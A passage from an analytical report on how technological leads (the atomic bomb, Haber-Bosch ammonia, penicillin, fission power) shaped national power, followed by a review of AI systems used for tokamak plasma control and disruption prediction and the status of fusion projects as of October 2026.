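Two atomic bombs were enough to help force Japan to surrender when it was already close to defeat. The American nuclear monopoly was much weaker against the Soviet Union than its reputation suggested. Figures declassified by the Department of Energy (1993) put the stockpile at 2 bombs in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures of 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same years, but on either count the arsenal was small until 1948. Hardly anyone knew this at the time. In a 1949 speech, Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that governed the bomb, complained that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred (Federation of American Scientists, *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

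Delivering the bombs was harder than making them. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the monopoly years, only 30 to 35 American bombers could carry an atomic weapon between 1946 and mid-1948, and they had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. Together the crews could prepare two a day, so readying the whole 1948 stockpile would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force late that year and ordered a simulated attack, no crew hit its target. Half the bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized weapon to destroy the target.

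American planners therefore expected to lose the first phase of a war. According to a policy paper that President Truman approved in November 1948, the Soviet army could overrun continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. In March 1949 the British counted about ten Western divisions available to resist it. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in Eastern Europe and at least 135 more at home. The American planners intended to retreat, bomb Soviet industry and raise a new army, because they did not believe atomic bombs alone would bring victory.

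The Berlin blockade of 1948 is the clearest example of the limits of the American atomic monopoly. The United States, Britain and France were preparing to create a West German state out of their occupation zones. Stalin saw this as a threat to Soviet security, and in June he cut the road, rail and river routes to the western half of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. He did this a year before he had his own bomb, although waiting would have been safer. Despite the monopoly, he had also refused to accept the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put all atomic resources under international control, or to loosen his hold on Eastern Europe.

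However, *The Soviet Union versus the United States* argues that fear of the bomb helped keep the crisis small. Soviet forces could have jammed the radars that guided the Western airlift, but their officers kept helping to manage the air routes. They also let food and coal into West Berlin from their zone and made no preparations for a wider war. After the airlift succeeded, Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, having failed to prevent the creation of a West German state. The study concedes that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American nuclear response when making decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to be careful, having just lost some 27 million people in a war.

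The American monopoly on the atomic bomb gave the Soviet Union a strong reason to catch up. After Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme and told his scientists that a Soviet bomb would "remove the great danger from us". Spies inside the Manhattan Project had already supplied much of the American design. To make its lead decisive, the United States would have had to stop the Soviet programme by threat or force. It had 13 bombs in 1947, when there was still time to do so, and 170 by the time the Soviet Union had tested its own.

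### The Haber-Bosch process

Explosives such as TNT require nitric acid, which before the First World War was cheapest to make from saltpetre, a nitrate mined in Chile's northern desert. Chilean saltpetre still accounted for more than half of the world's nitrogen production in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. The German chemist Wilhelm Ostwald warned in 1903 that a great power could leave its opponent almost unable to fight by closing Chile's few harbours.

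*Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) traces German ammonia synthesis from the laboratory to the war. In July 1909, Fritz Haber's laboratory in Karlsruhe showed visitors from the chemical company BASF an apparatus less than a metre high. It combined nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, at high temperature and 200 times atmospheric pressure, to make liquid ammonia.

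Carl Bosch of BASF then needed four years to turn this into a factory process. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, a metal so rare that the 100 grams BASF bought were probably most of the world's supply. Bosch's colleague Alwin Mittasch ran more than 2,000 experiments in 24 identical test units before he found that iron with a small additive would work. Meanwhile the steel reaction tubes kept bursting, because hot hydrogen under pressure seeped into the steel and removed its carbon, which made it brittle. In February 1911 Bosch solved the problem with a double wall. Hydrogen passed slowly through a soft iron lining, lost its pressure on the way, and escaped through small holes in the outer steel shell. The factory at Oppau began production on 9 September 1913 at 20 tons of ammonia a day.

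Haber began his ammonia experiments in 1904, so discovery took about five years and scaling up about four. By the serial formula, making discovery ten times faster would have cut the total from nine years to about four and a half. AI might also have shortened the search for a catalyst, which is similar to how it screens materials today. It would have helped less with the tubes, because nobody knew that hydrogen would ruin them until they burst.

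BASF's Oppau works made fertiliser until the war stalled in September 1914. German forces had captured more than 20,000 tons of saltpetre at Antwerp, but explosives makers needed that much in November alone, and at the end of the year the Royal Navy cut off direct supplies from Chile. A ton of ammonia contains as much nitrogen as five tons of saltpetre, so the 30 tons a day that Oppau soon produced could replace at most 4,500 tons of saltpetre a month, less than a quarter of what the army needed. Chemists also had to convert the ammonia into nitric acid, by a method still far from perfect. BASF's *1914*, part of the company's own history, records that the government gave ammonia production the highest priority by late 1914. The large increase in capacity came in 1917, when the company opened its second works, at Leuna.

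The breakthrough helped keep Germany in the war. *The Nitrogen Industry* (1922) judged that without it the defeat of Germany and its allies would have been "speedy and complete". Haber-Bosch deserves only part of the credit, because German output of cyanamide, an older nitrogen product made from coal, lime and electricity, rose more than twentyfold over the same years.

But the process did not give Germany an advantage over its enemies, who could still buy nitrate from Chile. Chilean nitrate exports peaked at almost 3 million tons during the war, and British production of powder and explosives rose from 50,000 tons in 1914 to more than 1.86 million in 1917, according to 1914-1918-online. Germany escaped a blockade and reached rough equality in one material, but it still lost the war. Cheap fusion power could similarly remove a weakness for a country that imports its fuel without giving it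 any new means of defeating a rival.

Nobody matched the process during the war, although its chemistry was public. Travis attributes this to the complex engineering. This suggests that a lead can last for years after the chemistry is public if rivals lack the skills to build the plant. Germany's defeat then helped end its lead. At the Versailles peace talks, Bosch persuaded the French not to close Oppau and Leuna, but had to let them use the ammonia patent in return, as heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process* recounts.

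### Penicillin

In September 1928, Alexander Fleming noticed in his London laboratory that a mould had killed the bacteria around it on a culture plate. He named the active substance penicillin, could not purify it, and moved on to other work. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took it up at Oxford more than ten years later. In May 1940 they injected eight mice with a lethal dose of bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead. In February 1941 they treated a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, but the supply ran out and he died.

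Those ten idle years were a missed opportunity like the one Amodei sees in CRISPR. Anyone could have read Fleming's paper in a library, but libraries also held papers on other promising substances that led nowhere.

Once the Oxford team had shown that penicillin worked, the main obstacle was producing enough of it. The mould grew only on surfaces, in bottles and pans, and yielded tiny amounts. Britain's factories were busy with the war, so Florey took the work to the United States in July 1941. Scientists at a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, fed the mould corn steep liquor, a waste product of starch making, and grew it submerged in deep tanks. They also found a far more productive strain on a rotting melon. American output rose from 21 billion units in 1943 to more than 1,600 billion in 1944 and 6,800 billion in 1945.

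The Allies had enough penicillin to treat the wounded of the Normandy landings in June 1944, while Germany and Japan had only small experimental quantities. Penicillin saved many lives and returned soldiers to duty sooner. But the German army could still treat infections with sulfa drugs, an earlier German invention that both sides used. The Allies were already winning by 1944, and there is no good evidence that penicillin changed the outcome of the war.

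After the war, the leaders gave away most of their advantage. American firms licensed deep-tank production to British ones, and the United Nations relief agency supplied penicillin factories to several European countries, including Poland and Yugoslavia. The American occupation authorities helped Japan start production. The exclusive period of four to six years is therefore weak evidence of how long a determined leader could have kept the drug to itself. The spread of production supports Christiano's view that owners of an invention usually prefer to sell or share it.

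### Civil fission power

Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942, only four years after the discovery of fission. The first reactor to supply a public grid opened at Obninsk, near Moscow, in June 1954. Britain followed in 1956 and the United States in 1957. No country gained much from a temporary monopoly on nuclear power, because these plants were few and their electricity was expensive.

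Nuclear power in the United States cost much more than expected. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that Americans would one day have electricity "too cheap to meter", though he may have been thinking of fusion. Reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times what their builders had estimated. Designs grew larger before anyone had experience of running the smaller ones, regulators changed the rules during construction, and high interest rates made every year of delay more expensive. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then placed no new orders for about three decades. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which entered service in 2023 and 2024, were seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion.

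France did better. After the 1973 oil shock, it ordered dozens of reactors of a few standard designs from one manufacturer for one state utility, and by the mid-1980s they supplied about two thirds of its electricity. By then, Belgium also got more than half of its electricity from nuclear power. French construction costs still rose during the programme, though much less than American ones. South Korea, which also repeated standard designs, brought its costs down.

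France became less dependent on imported fuel and began exporting electricity, but it did not overtake Germany or the United States economically. Cars and lorries still needed oil, and its nuclear reactors cost too much to make electricity dramatically cheaper. Uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, and most of the rest pays for the plant. A fusion plant would likewise have cheap fuel and expensive machinery.

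Fission had its greatest strategic effect at sea, where cost mattered less because navies would pay for an advantage that electricity companies could not have afforded. The American submarine *Nautilus* first sailed under nuclear power in January 1955. It could stay submerged for weeks, while older submarines had to surface or raise an air pipe to recharge their batteries. The Soviet Union had a nuclear submarine under way by 1958, so the United States was the only country with one for about three and a half years.

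### Ding's theory of diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding uses cases like these to explain why some countries overtake others. He argues against the leading-sector theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes Daniel Drezner's summary of that theory, in which a great power becomes dominant through a near-monopoly on innovation in a few leading industries. Ding thinks the country that spreads a general-purpose technology most widely through its economy gains the most, whoever invented it. He defines such a technology as one that, like electricity, keeps improving, has uses in many industries, and makes other inventions more valuable.

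Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead because it had many mechanics and engineers who could bring machinery into one trade after another. In the second, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States became the most productive economy by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts across its factories. American firms had pioneered fewer than a third of the main innovations in steel, electricity, chemicals and cars. In the third, Japan dominated consumer electronics and other leading industries in the 1980s. According to leading-sector theory, Japan should have overtaken the United States, but it did not. Ding argues that this was because American companies used computers across many more industries.

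In each case he looks for what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training that help large numbers of ordinary engineers master the new technology. British mechanics learned at evening lectures, and American programmers took degrees in computer science. He also tests rival explanations, such as the pressure of foreign threats, and uses statistics from a larger group of countries to check whether those with better software training adopted computers more widely.

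*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) collects four reviews of Ding's book and his reply. Drezner accepts that diffusion matters, but objects that Ding's theory works only in hindsight, since nobody can be sure in advance which technologies will prove to be general-purpose. Ding replies that researchers can estimate early how general a technology is, for example by counting the classes of patent that mention it. Drezner also objects that the book leaves out politics, although every new technology has losers who may resist it. Wei and Solingen find a similar problem of hindsight with skill infrastructure. They say Ding does not specify in advance which institutions count as good, so he risks calling them good because diffusion followed. Ding concedes that he has not given precise criteria.

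David Kang objects that Japan was too small to overtake the United States, whatever it did with computers. China has four times the American population, so it could match the American economy with a quarter of the output per person. Ding answers that power depends on efficiency as well as size. On that measure Japan came close in the early 1990s, when its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Both may be partly right, since Japan could have been a serious rival in efficiency and still have had too few people to become the larger economy.

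Ding's theory implies that a monopoly on fusion plants or medicines would shift power less than their promoters expect. Fusion would be a new way to produce electricity, which every advanced economy already uses widely. It could matter a great deal if it made electricity much cheaper, but the advantage would go to the countries that found the most uses for the cheaper power. A medicine treats particular diseases and has no uses in other industries. AI fits his definition much better than fusion, new drugs or advanced weapons do.

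But Ding is explaining productivity. In a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a European trade policy institute, he said that he explains how technology gave Britain economic leadership, not why it became a great power overall. A lead in one industry can matter in war even if it hardly affects the wider economy. By Ding's measure, Germany's chemical industry was a disappointment because it did not make Germany the most productive economy, yet it supplied the nitrates that let Germany fight for four years in the First World War.

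### Horowitz's theory of adoption

Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, summarises his adoption capacity theory in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He argues that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who benefits, depends on what it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. Cost depends on the price of each unit and whether anyone can buy the technology on the civilian market. Organisational change is greatest when an innovation alters what a force regards as its main task, or threatens the people who run it, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

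His best-known example is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented it in 1918 but, as the world's leading battleship force, used carrier aircraft mainly to spot targets for its battleships. The Japanese and American navies treated the carrier as a mobile airfield and used its aircraft to attack from far beyond the range of any gun. Britain had the invention and the money but lost its lead because its admirals were attached to battleships.

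In his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz compared aircraft carriers, battle fleets, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. He argued that rich countries stay ahead by adopting expensive innovations that fit their existing habits, while cheap but disruptive innovations favor newcomers, who have fewer habits to give up. Suicide bombing costs very little, but older militant groups with established methods, such as the Provisional IRA, did not take it up.

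Horowitz argued that if military AI resembles commercial AI, it will spread quickly and the first country to use it will gain little. He thought the leaders would keep their advantage for longer if the important uses come from secret military research or need more computing power than most countries can afford. He was writing about narrow systems for tasks such as recognising images, so his article does not cover AI that does the research itself.

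The atomic bomb fits the theory only in part. It was extremely expensive and needed little organisational change at first, since bomber crews already knew how to attack cities. High cost should therefore have protected the American lead, but how much a government will spend on a weapon depends on how frightened it is. The Soviet government built the bomb in four years by giving it priority over almost everything else, even though its economy was about a third the size of the American one in 1949 and much of the country was still in ruins.

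Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *International Security* in 2019 that modern weapons have become so complex that a rival cannot easily copy them, even with stolen designs and plenty of money, because it lacks the experience that the original makers built up over decades. If so, rivals must overcome the difficulty of copying a weapon as well as that of adopting it, and a lead in the most advanced weapons could last longer than Horowitz's theory suggests. Wartime Haber-Bosch is an early example of the same effect. Horowitz's theory also shares a weakness with Ding's, since it is easier to recognize that a navy was too rigid after it has lost its lead.

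Horowitz's theory has different implications for different weapons. A cyberweapon costs little to copy and suits organisations that already attack networks, so a lead in it should be short. A new sensor for finding submarines would be expensive, but navies already hunt submarines and would know how to use it. A force of autonomous drones could be cheap but threaten the careers of the officers who would have to approve it, so the country that invented it might be slow to use it.

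### Limits of the historical record

Four cases are too few to support an average. The exclusive periods of four to seven years look consistent, but they ended for different reasons. Spies and a crash programme shortened the American lead in the bomb. Germany's defeat in war opened its ammonia technology to rivals, and the owners of penicillin shared it. A fifth case could easily fall outside the range.

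These four cases are also famous because they worked. The United States spent about a billion dollars between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could stay in the air for days. It cancelled the project without making a nuclear-powered flight. Long-range missiles had made the bomber unnecessary. Histories of technology and power seldom include such projects, so anyone who judges from the famous cases will overestimate the chance that a promising idea leads to a usable weapon or power plant.

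War also shortened the lags. Governments paid for the bomb, wartime ammonia and penicillin with little regard to cost, and accepted risks that they would refuse in peacetime. A country that feared falling behind might do the same, but a company building fusion plants for profit would not. Civil fission, the one case that depended mainly on peacetime budgets, took three to four times as long to reach mass use as the others did on average.

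Machines did not do the research in any of these cases. Mittasch's 24 test units perhaps came closest to automated discovery, but people still loaded every sample. There is also no precedent for a country that could automate both its research and the construction of its factories and power plants.

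## Laboratory experiments with AI control of fusion plasma

People did the research in all of the historical cases, but fusion laboratories have been testing AI on real plasmas for several years. Most of these experiments focus on one step, keeping the plasma hot and stable inside a tokamak. They show fairly well what AI can do at that step, but they rarely measure how much time it saves.

### Why plasma is hard to hold

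The magnetic field lines in a tokamak spiral around the ring and form nested surfaces. Heat moves quickly along the field lines but slowly from one surface to the next, so the centre can be extremely hot while the wall stays intact. Part of the field comes from an electric current in the plasma, so anything that disturbs the plasma also disturbs the field that holds it.

Tearing instabilities begin on surfaces where the field lines close on themselves. On one such surface, a line goes around the ring twice the long way for every turn the short way. Physicists call this ratio the safety factor, q, and here it is 2. A small disturbance can break the field lines and rejoin them differently, creating a magnetic island that heat leaks across. If the island grows, the whole plasma may be lost.

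Edge bursts, or edge-localised modes, happen because the pressure in a well-confined plasma drops steeply at the edge. When the drop becomes too steep, the edge becomes unstable and releases heat and particles onto the wall. The pressure then builds up again until the next burst. A small research machine can withstand this, but repeated bursts would wear away the reactor wall in a power plant.

A disruption is the sudden loss of the whole plasma. In present machines, the heat escapes in about a millisecond and the current then dies away over anywhere from a few to several hundred milliseconds, according to Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *A real-time disruption prediction and mitigation system for the EXL-50U spherical torus*. The heat, magnetic forces and beams of very fast electrons can all damage the machine. Larger machines store more energy, so a disruption can do more damage. ITER,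 the international tokamak under construction in France, has to keep its disruption rate below 1% in full-power operation, as Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) note in *Experiment-free disruption prediction for new devices enabled by synthetic diagnostic data augmentation*.

### The control loop

Research tokamaks run in pulses called shots, many of which last only a few seconds. That is too fast for anyone to steer the plasma by hand, so computers repeat a control loop throughout the shot. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes such a loop on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego. The system, PACMAN, lets different teams run their AI models within one framework.

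The loop starts with sensors. Magnetic measurements give the plasma's shape in under a millisecond, while temperature and density profiles arrive every 20 milliseconds. PACMAN checks these data for faults, such as an impossible temperature or an out-of-date reading. A model then uses the data to predict, for example, the probability of a tearing instability in the near future. A controller converts the prediction into a request, such as more heating power. Finally, PACMAN applies safety limits and passes the request to other software, which works out the exact commands for the hardware.

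If an essential measurement is missing, the controller sends no command. If two controllers make conflicting requests, PACMAN sends neither and alerts the operators. Its designers admit that doing nothing can be more dangerous than doing the wrong thing.

The calculation is often the fastest part of the control loop. PACMAN's tearing model runs in 0.6 milliseconds. *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate test on the same machine, which involved steering the mirrors that aim microwave beams into the plasma. The software took about 20 milliseconds to calculate where the beams would go, but the mirrors took about half a second to turn. A faster AI model would make almost no difference to that delay, and shortening it would require redesigning the mirrors.

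### Reinforcement learning on TCV and DIII-D

In 2022, Jonas Degrave and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in *Nature* that a neural network had controlled the magnets of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. They trained it entirely in a simulator by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many actions and scores higher the closer it comes to a goal. On the real machine, the network read 92 measurements and set the voltages of 19 magnet coils 10,000 times a second.

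Engineers normally design several separate controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape, and adjust them for each new type of plasma. DeepMind's network controlled all three at once, after TCV's ordinary system had started the plasma. It produced several shapes and held two separate plasmas in the chamber for 200 milliseconds. The team set up the scoring to keep the network away from conditions that the simulator modelled badly. The experiment showed precise control of shape for a second or two, but did not test whether the plasma could produce more fusion energy.

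In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Jaemin Seo and colleagues tackled tearing on DIII-D. They trained a network on past shots to predict tearing up to 300 milliseconds ahead, then used reinforcement learning to train a controller that adjusted the heating beams and the plasma's shape. Higher pressure produces more fusion but also makes tearing more likely, so simply turning down the heating would reduce the risk but also the fusion output. They therefore rewarded the controller for keeping the pressure high while the predicted risk stayed below a limit. In the experiment, it avoided the tearing that had occurred in a comparable shot under conventional control. This is good evidence that the method can work, but a few shots on one machine cannot show how often it would fail.

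Other teams have since extended AI control of plasma. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to plasma rotation in DIII-D, and *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (2026) reports a demonstration on MAST Upgrade in Britain.

### PACMAN's five experiments

Most earlier AI controllers were one-off projects. The PACMAN team describes five experiments that used the same framework for different jobs.

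| Experiment | Purpose | What it adjusts | Calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Reach a target pressure and form an insulating layer inside the plasma | Beam and microwave power | 0.8 ms |
| Tearing control | Prevent tearing | Microwave mirrors | 0.6 ms |
| Edge-burst prediction | Warn of bursts in a normally burst-free plasma | Nothing directly | 0.2 ms |
| Wave control | Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Beam power | 0.65 ms |
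| Profile control | Match target profiles across the plasma | Beams, microwaves and gas | 15 ms |

Only the reinforcement learning experiment left the choice of commands entirely to AI, within fixed safety limits. In the tearing experiment, AI estimated the risk and a simple rule written by people chose the response. When the probability of tearing rose above 10%, one microwave source was redirected to the surface where q is 2, to drive current there and prevent a magnetic island from forming. At 20%, a second source joined it. This arrangement is easier to check than a network that chooses every action, and operators can change the thresholds without retraining the AI.

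The edge-burst model gave a median warning time of about 100 milliseconds. Physicists do not yet understand why these occasional bursts happen, so the team trained the model on more than ten years of experiments instead of writing equations for the bursts. The profile controller matched targets for density and rotation at 33 points across the plasma.

The paper gives no success rates for the five experiments and leaves most detailed results to separate publications. It shows that one team can put many kinds of AI controller on a working tokamak, which should make later experiments quicker to set up. PACMAN is still too slow for the fastest problems, such as a plasma that drifts up or down and hits the wall within a millisecond.

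### How well AI predicts disruptions

If control fails, a disruption predictor can trigger an emergency response, such as injecting a large amount of gas to spread the heat more evenly. The predictor has to give enough warning without shutting down healthy plasmas.

Zhou and colleagues tested a disruption predictor on EXL-50U, a tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. Their network read eight signals every millisecond, and the full process from sensor to command almost always took less than a millisecond. In 160 shots, it caught 42 of 51 disruptions (82%) at least 15 milliseconds ahead and raised false alarms in 18 of the 109 normal shots (16.5%). In earlier tests on shuffled data from older shots, the false alarm rate had been 7.2%. The team expected the shuffled tests to look better because their training and test data included shots from the same periods. A predictor can get worse as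 operating conditions change, even on a single machine.

They also showed how the plasma responded to injected gas in a separate shot. The temperature collapsed about 5 milliseconds after the trigger, but this delay is approximate because they measured the temperature only every 20 milliseconds. One shot is too few to show how much damage the system would prevent.

The false alarm rate matters more as disruptions become rarer. Across 10,000 shots, 100 of which ended in disruption, a predictor this accurate would catch about 82 of the 100 disruptions. It would also raise about 1,600 false alarms, or about 20 for every disruption caught. In a power plant, each false alarm could cause an unnecessary shutdown.

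Stricter limits on false alarms reduce the number of disruptions caught. Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026), in *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, compared several methods on recorded data from three tokamaks. They set the alarm threshold so that about 1% of normal shots would trigger it, and required 40 milliseconds of warning, a standard based on ITER's protection system. They scored each method with F1, which combines the share of disruptions caught in time with the share of alarms that were correct, and has a maximum of 1.

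The best average F1 scores were 0.78 on EAST in China, 0.38 on DIII-D and 0.31 on Alcator C-Mod, a former tokamak at MIT. The scoring is strict, because late and repeated alarms count as false. The results were also unstable, with the best method on DIII-D scoring 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61 in three training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The models were much better at ranking shots by risk than the F1 scores suggest, so part of the problem is choosing an alarm threshold that still works on new shots.

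Models can also detect disruption risk early from very little data. *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used only the first 35 to 40 milliseconds of 1,178 shots on ADITYA, an Indian tokamak. Given one shot that disrupted and one that did not, the best model ranked the disruptive one as riskier 87% of the time. This is well above chance but far from good enough to protect a power plant on its own.

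### Moving a predictor to a new machine

Engineers cannot let a large new tokamak disrupt hundreds of times to collect training data, so they would prefer to train a predictor on older machines and have it ready for the first shot. Liu and colleagues tried this with EAST and J-TEXT, a smaller Chinese tokamak. Their model was about 91% accurate on EAST. They then tested it on 1,596 J-TEXT shots, 296 of which ended in disruption, without training it on any real J-TEXT disruptions.

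| Training | Disruptions caught | False alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAST disruptions only | 99% | 91% | 26% |
| With earlier training on unlabelled EAST data | 79% | 56% | 50% |
| With raw simulated J-TEXT signals added | 92% | 73% | 39% |
| With adjusted simulated signals added | 69% | 45% | 57% |
| No model, always predicting "no disruption" | 0% | 0% | 81% |

The first model raised an alarm on almost every shot. Adding simulated signals from J-TEXT made the second model worse at first, because they lacked the noise of real sensor data. The team then gave the simulated signals the frequency pattern of real EAST data. This produced the best AI result, but only about a quarter of that model's alarms were correct.

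This result comes from one pair of machines that differ in size, shape and length of shot, and a predictor may transfer better between similar tokamaks. *TokaMind* (2026) instead presents a general model, trained on many kinds of data from the British tokamak MAST, that researchers can adapt to new tasks.

The shortage of data will be hard to overcome. In *TOKAMARK*, Rousseau, Jackson and colleagues (2026) describe fusion data as scarce and scattered across institutions. They put each shot at two to three seconds, so the more than 30,000 shots that MAST produced between 1999 and 2013 add up to at most about a day of plasma. They also warn that a trained model may fail silently in conditions not covered by its training data.

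### TORAX and what a simulator can replace

Simulators can supply some of the missing experience. In 2025, Google DeepMind and the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems announced that they would use one called TORAX to plan the operation of SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth is building in Massachusetts. TORAX calculates how temperature, density and current vary from the centre of the plasma to its edge. Detailed simulations of turbulence take too long to run thousands of times, so TORAX can use neural networks that approximate their results.

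A reinforcement learning program then searches for good ways to run SPARC. It proposes settings for the fuel, heating and magnets, TORAX estimates the result, and the program keeps adjusting the settings to get more fusion power without exceeding the machine's limits. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Google DeepMind and CFS take fusion to the next level* compares this to planning a flight. The partners may later use AI to help control the machine as it runs, for example by changing the plasma's shape to spread heat over the wall.

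The company says AI could speed up learning on SPARC, but does not estimate by how much. It has a commercial interest in making this claim, and so does Google, which has invested in the company and agreed to buy power from its first plant. The claim is still plausible, because engineers can reject bad settings in a simulator instead of trying them on the machine.

Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development*, trained a single controller to take over a small simulated EAST plasma just after it has formed and bring it to the current, density and shape a designer requests. Designers normally have to retune a controller for each plan they simulate. The controller formed the right type of plasma in 86% of 1,024 simulated tests and held it to the end of the 1.2-second run in 58%. At the highest currents, it held the plasma to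 the end in only 28% of tests. The team believes many of those targets are beyond what the machine could do without extra heating, which would be useful for a designer to know.

But these percentages come from a simulator that the team assumed was correct. In its three sample runs, q at the centre of the plasma settled at 0.5 to 0.6. In real tokamaks, the core usually goes through repeated small crashes once q falls below 1, so a real plasma might have behaved differently. A simulator can replace many rehearsals and routine tests, but it cannot reveal an effect that its equations leave out. DeepMind's success on TCV is encouraging partly because the magnetic forces that shape a plasma are well understood. Turbulence and disruptions are much harder to simulate.

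### Laser fusion, magnets and materials

Researchers also use AI in laser fusion, which crushes a small fuel capsule instead of holding a plasma in place. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California first got more energy from the fuel than its lasers delivered. Brian Spears and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2025 that their model, which combined simulations, deep learning and data from earlier shots, had predicted a more than 70% chance that the experiment would succeed. The forecast was useful, but one success cannot show whether 70% was the right figure. People had also designed the experiment, so its success provides little evidence of how much sooner AI could have achieved the same result.

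AI can also suggest magnet designs and wall materials, but testing still limits progress, because a superconducting magnet has to be run at full current and a wall material has to withstand years of neutron bombardment.

### A plasma that heats itself

No tokamak has yet produced a plasma heated mainly by its own fusion. The neutrons escape, so only the fifth of the fusion energy carried by helium nuclei heats the plasma. Fusion's share of the heating is therefore Q/(Q + 5). JET, a former tokamak in Britain, reached a Q of about 0.67 in 1997, which gives a share of about 12%. At a Q of 1 the share is only 17%, so a tokamak that passes this milestone would still depend mostly on outside heating. Fusion becomes the main source of heat above a Q of 5 and supplies two thirds of it at a Q of 10.

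The capsules at the National Ignition Facility have passed this point, but they burn for less than a billionth of a second and nobody controls the burn, so their data are little help in controlling a tokamak.

Self-heating makes control harder because operators can directly adjust only the heating supplied from outside. A hotter plasma also produces more fusion, which can heat it further. The fast helium nuclei produced by fusion may set off the same kind of waves that PACMAN suppressed by reducing beam power, but operators cannot turn down the nuclei as they can a beam. Liu and colleagues warn that existing data contain no examples of disruptions caused by self-heating.

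The first country to run such a tokamak would have training data that nobody else has. This could help it improve its own machine faster, but the J-TEXT results suggest that the data might be of limited use to a rival with a different design, which would have to collect its own.

Better AI in general may matter less. Zhou and colleagues trained their predictor on a single consumer graphics card, and one of the main tools for running networks in PACMAN limits each file to about 3 megabytes. A country does not need the largest AI models or data centres to build controllers like these. Large computers would be more useful for simulation, and Liu and colleagues say the computing needed for detailed simulations was the main limit on their work. But TORAX is open-source, and Chinese, American and European teams publish many of their methods, so a lead in plasma control would be hard to keep unless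 it depended on secret data or on a machine that others could not build.

Even a perfectly stable plasma would send neutrons into the walls, use up tritium that the plant has to replace, and need an expensive machine around it. Good control can make parts last longer and keep a plant running for more of the year, but it cannot make up for a wall that fails too soon or a plant that costs too much to build.

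## Fusion plants under construction and studies of their cost

No fusion machine has yet sent electricity to a grid. Companies and governments are building several that should come closer to doing so, and their schedules are the best evidence of how long the work other than plasma control takes. Economists have tried to estimate what fusion power would cost and how quickly that cost would fall.

### The main projects

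The table gives the position in October 2026.

| Project | Built | Demonstrated | Early target | Present target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC (United States) | About 80% complete in July | Magnets work in separate tests; no plasma yet | Start in 2025 | Start and Q above 1 in 2027 |
| ARC (United States) | Site chosen, magnet tape on order | Nothing yet | On the grid about 2033 | On the grid in the early 2030s |
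| Helion (United States) | Seventh prototype running, first plant begun | Fusion, but no public proof of net electricity | Net electricity in 2024 | Power for Microsoft by 2028 |
| National Ignition Facility (United States) | Complete since 2009 | Q of about 4 in single shots | Q above 1 by 2012 | Reached in December 2022 |
| ITER (international, in France) | Main chamber in assembly | No plasma yet | First tests in 2020 | First research in 2034, full tests in 2039 |
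| BEST (China) | In assembly since 2025 | No plasma yet | Complete by the end of 2027 | Unchanged |
| Japan's programme | JT-60SA tokamak complete | First plasma in 2023 | Electricity around 2050 | Electricity in the 2030s |

Commonwealth Fusion Systems has delayed the start of SPARC by two years, according to a review from the German economic research institute DIW (Dering, Wimmers and colleagues, *Nuclear fusion research shifts focus*, 2026). In January, the company's marketing chief said SPARC was roughly 70% complete (Los Angeles Times, *The ‘Power Move’*, 2026). By late July, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, said it was 80% complete and gave no new completion date (POWER Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). At that pace, SPARC would be finished around August 2027, although such percentages are rough.

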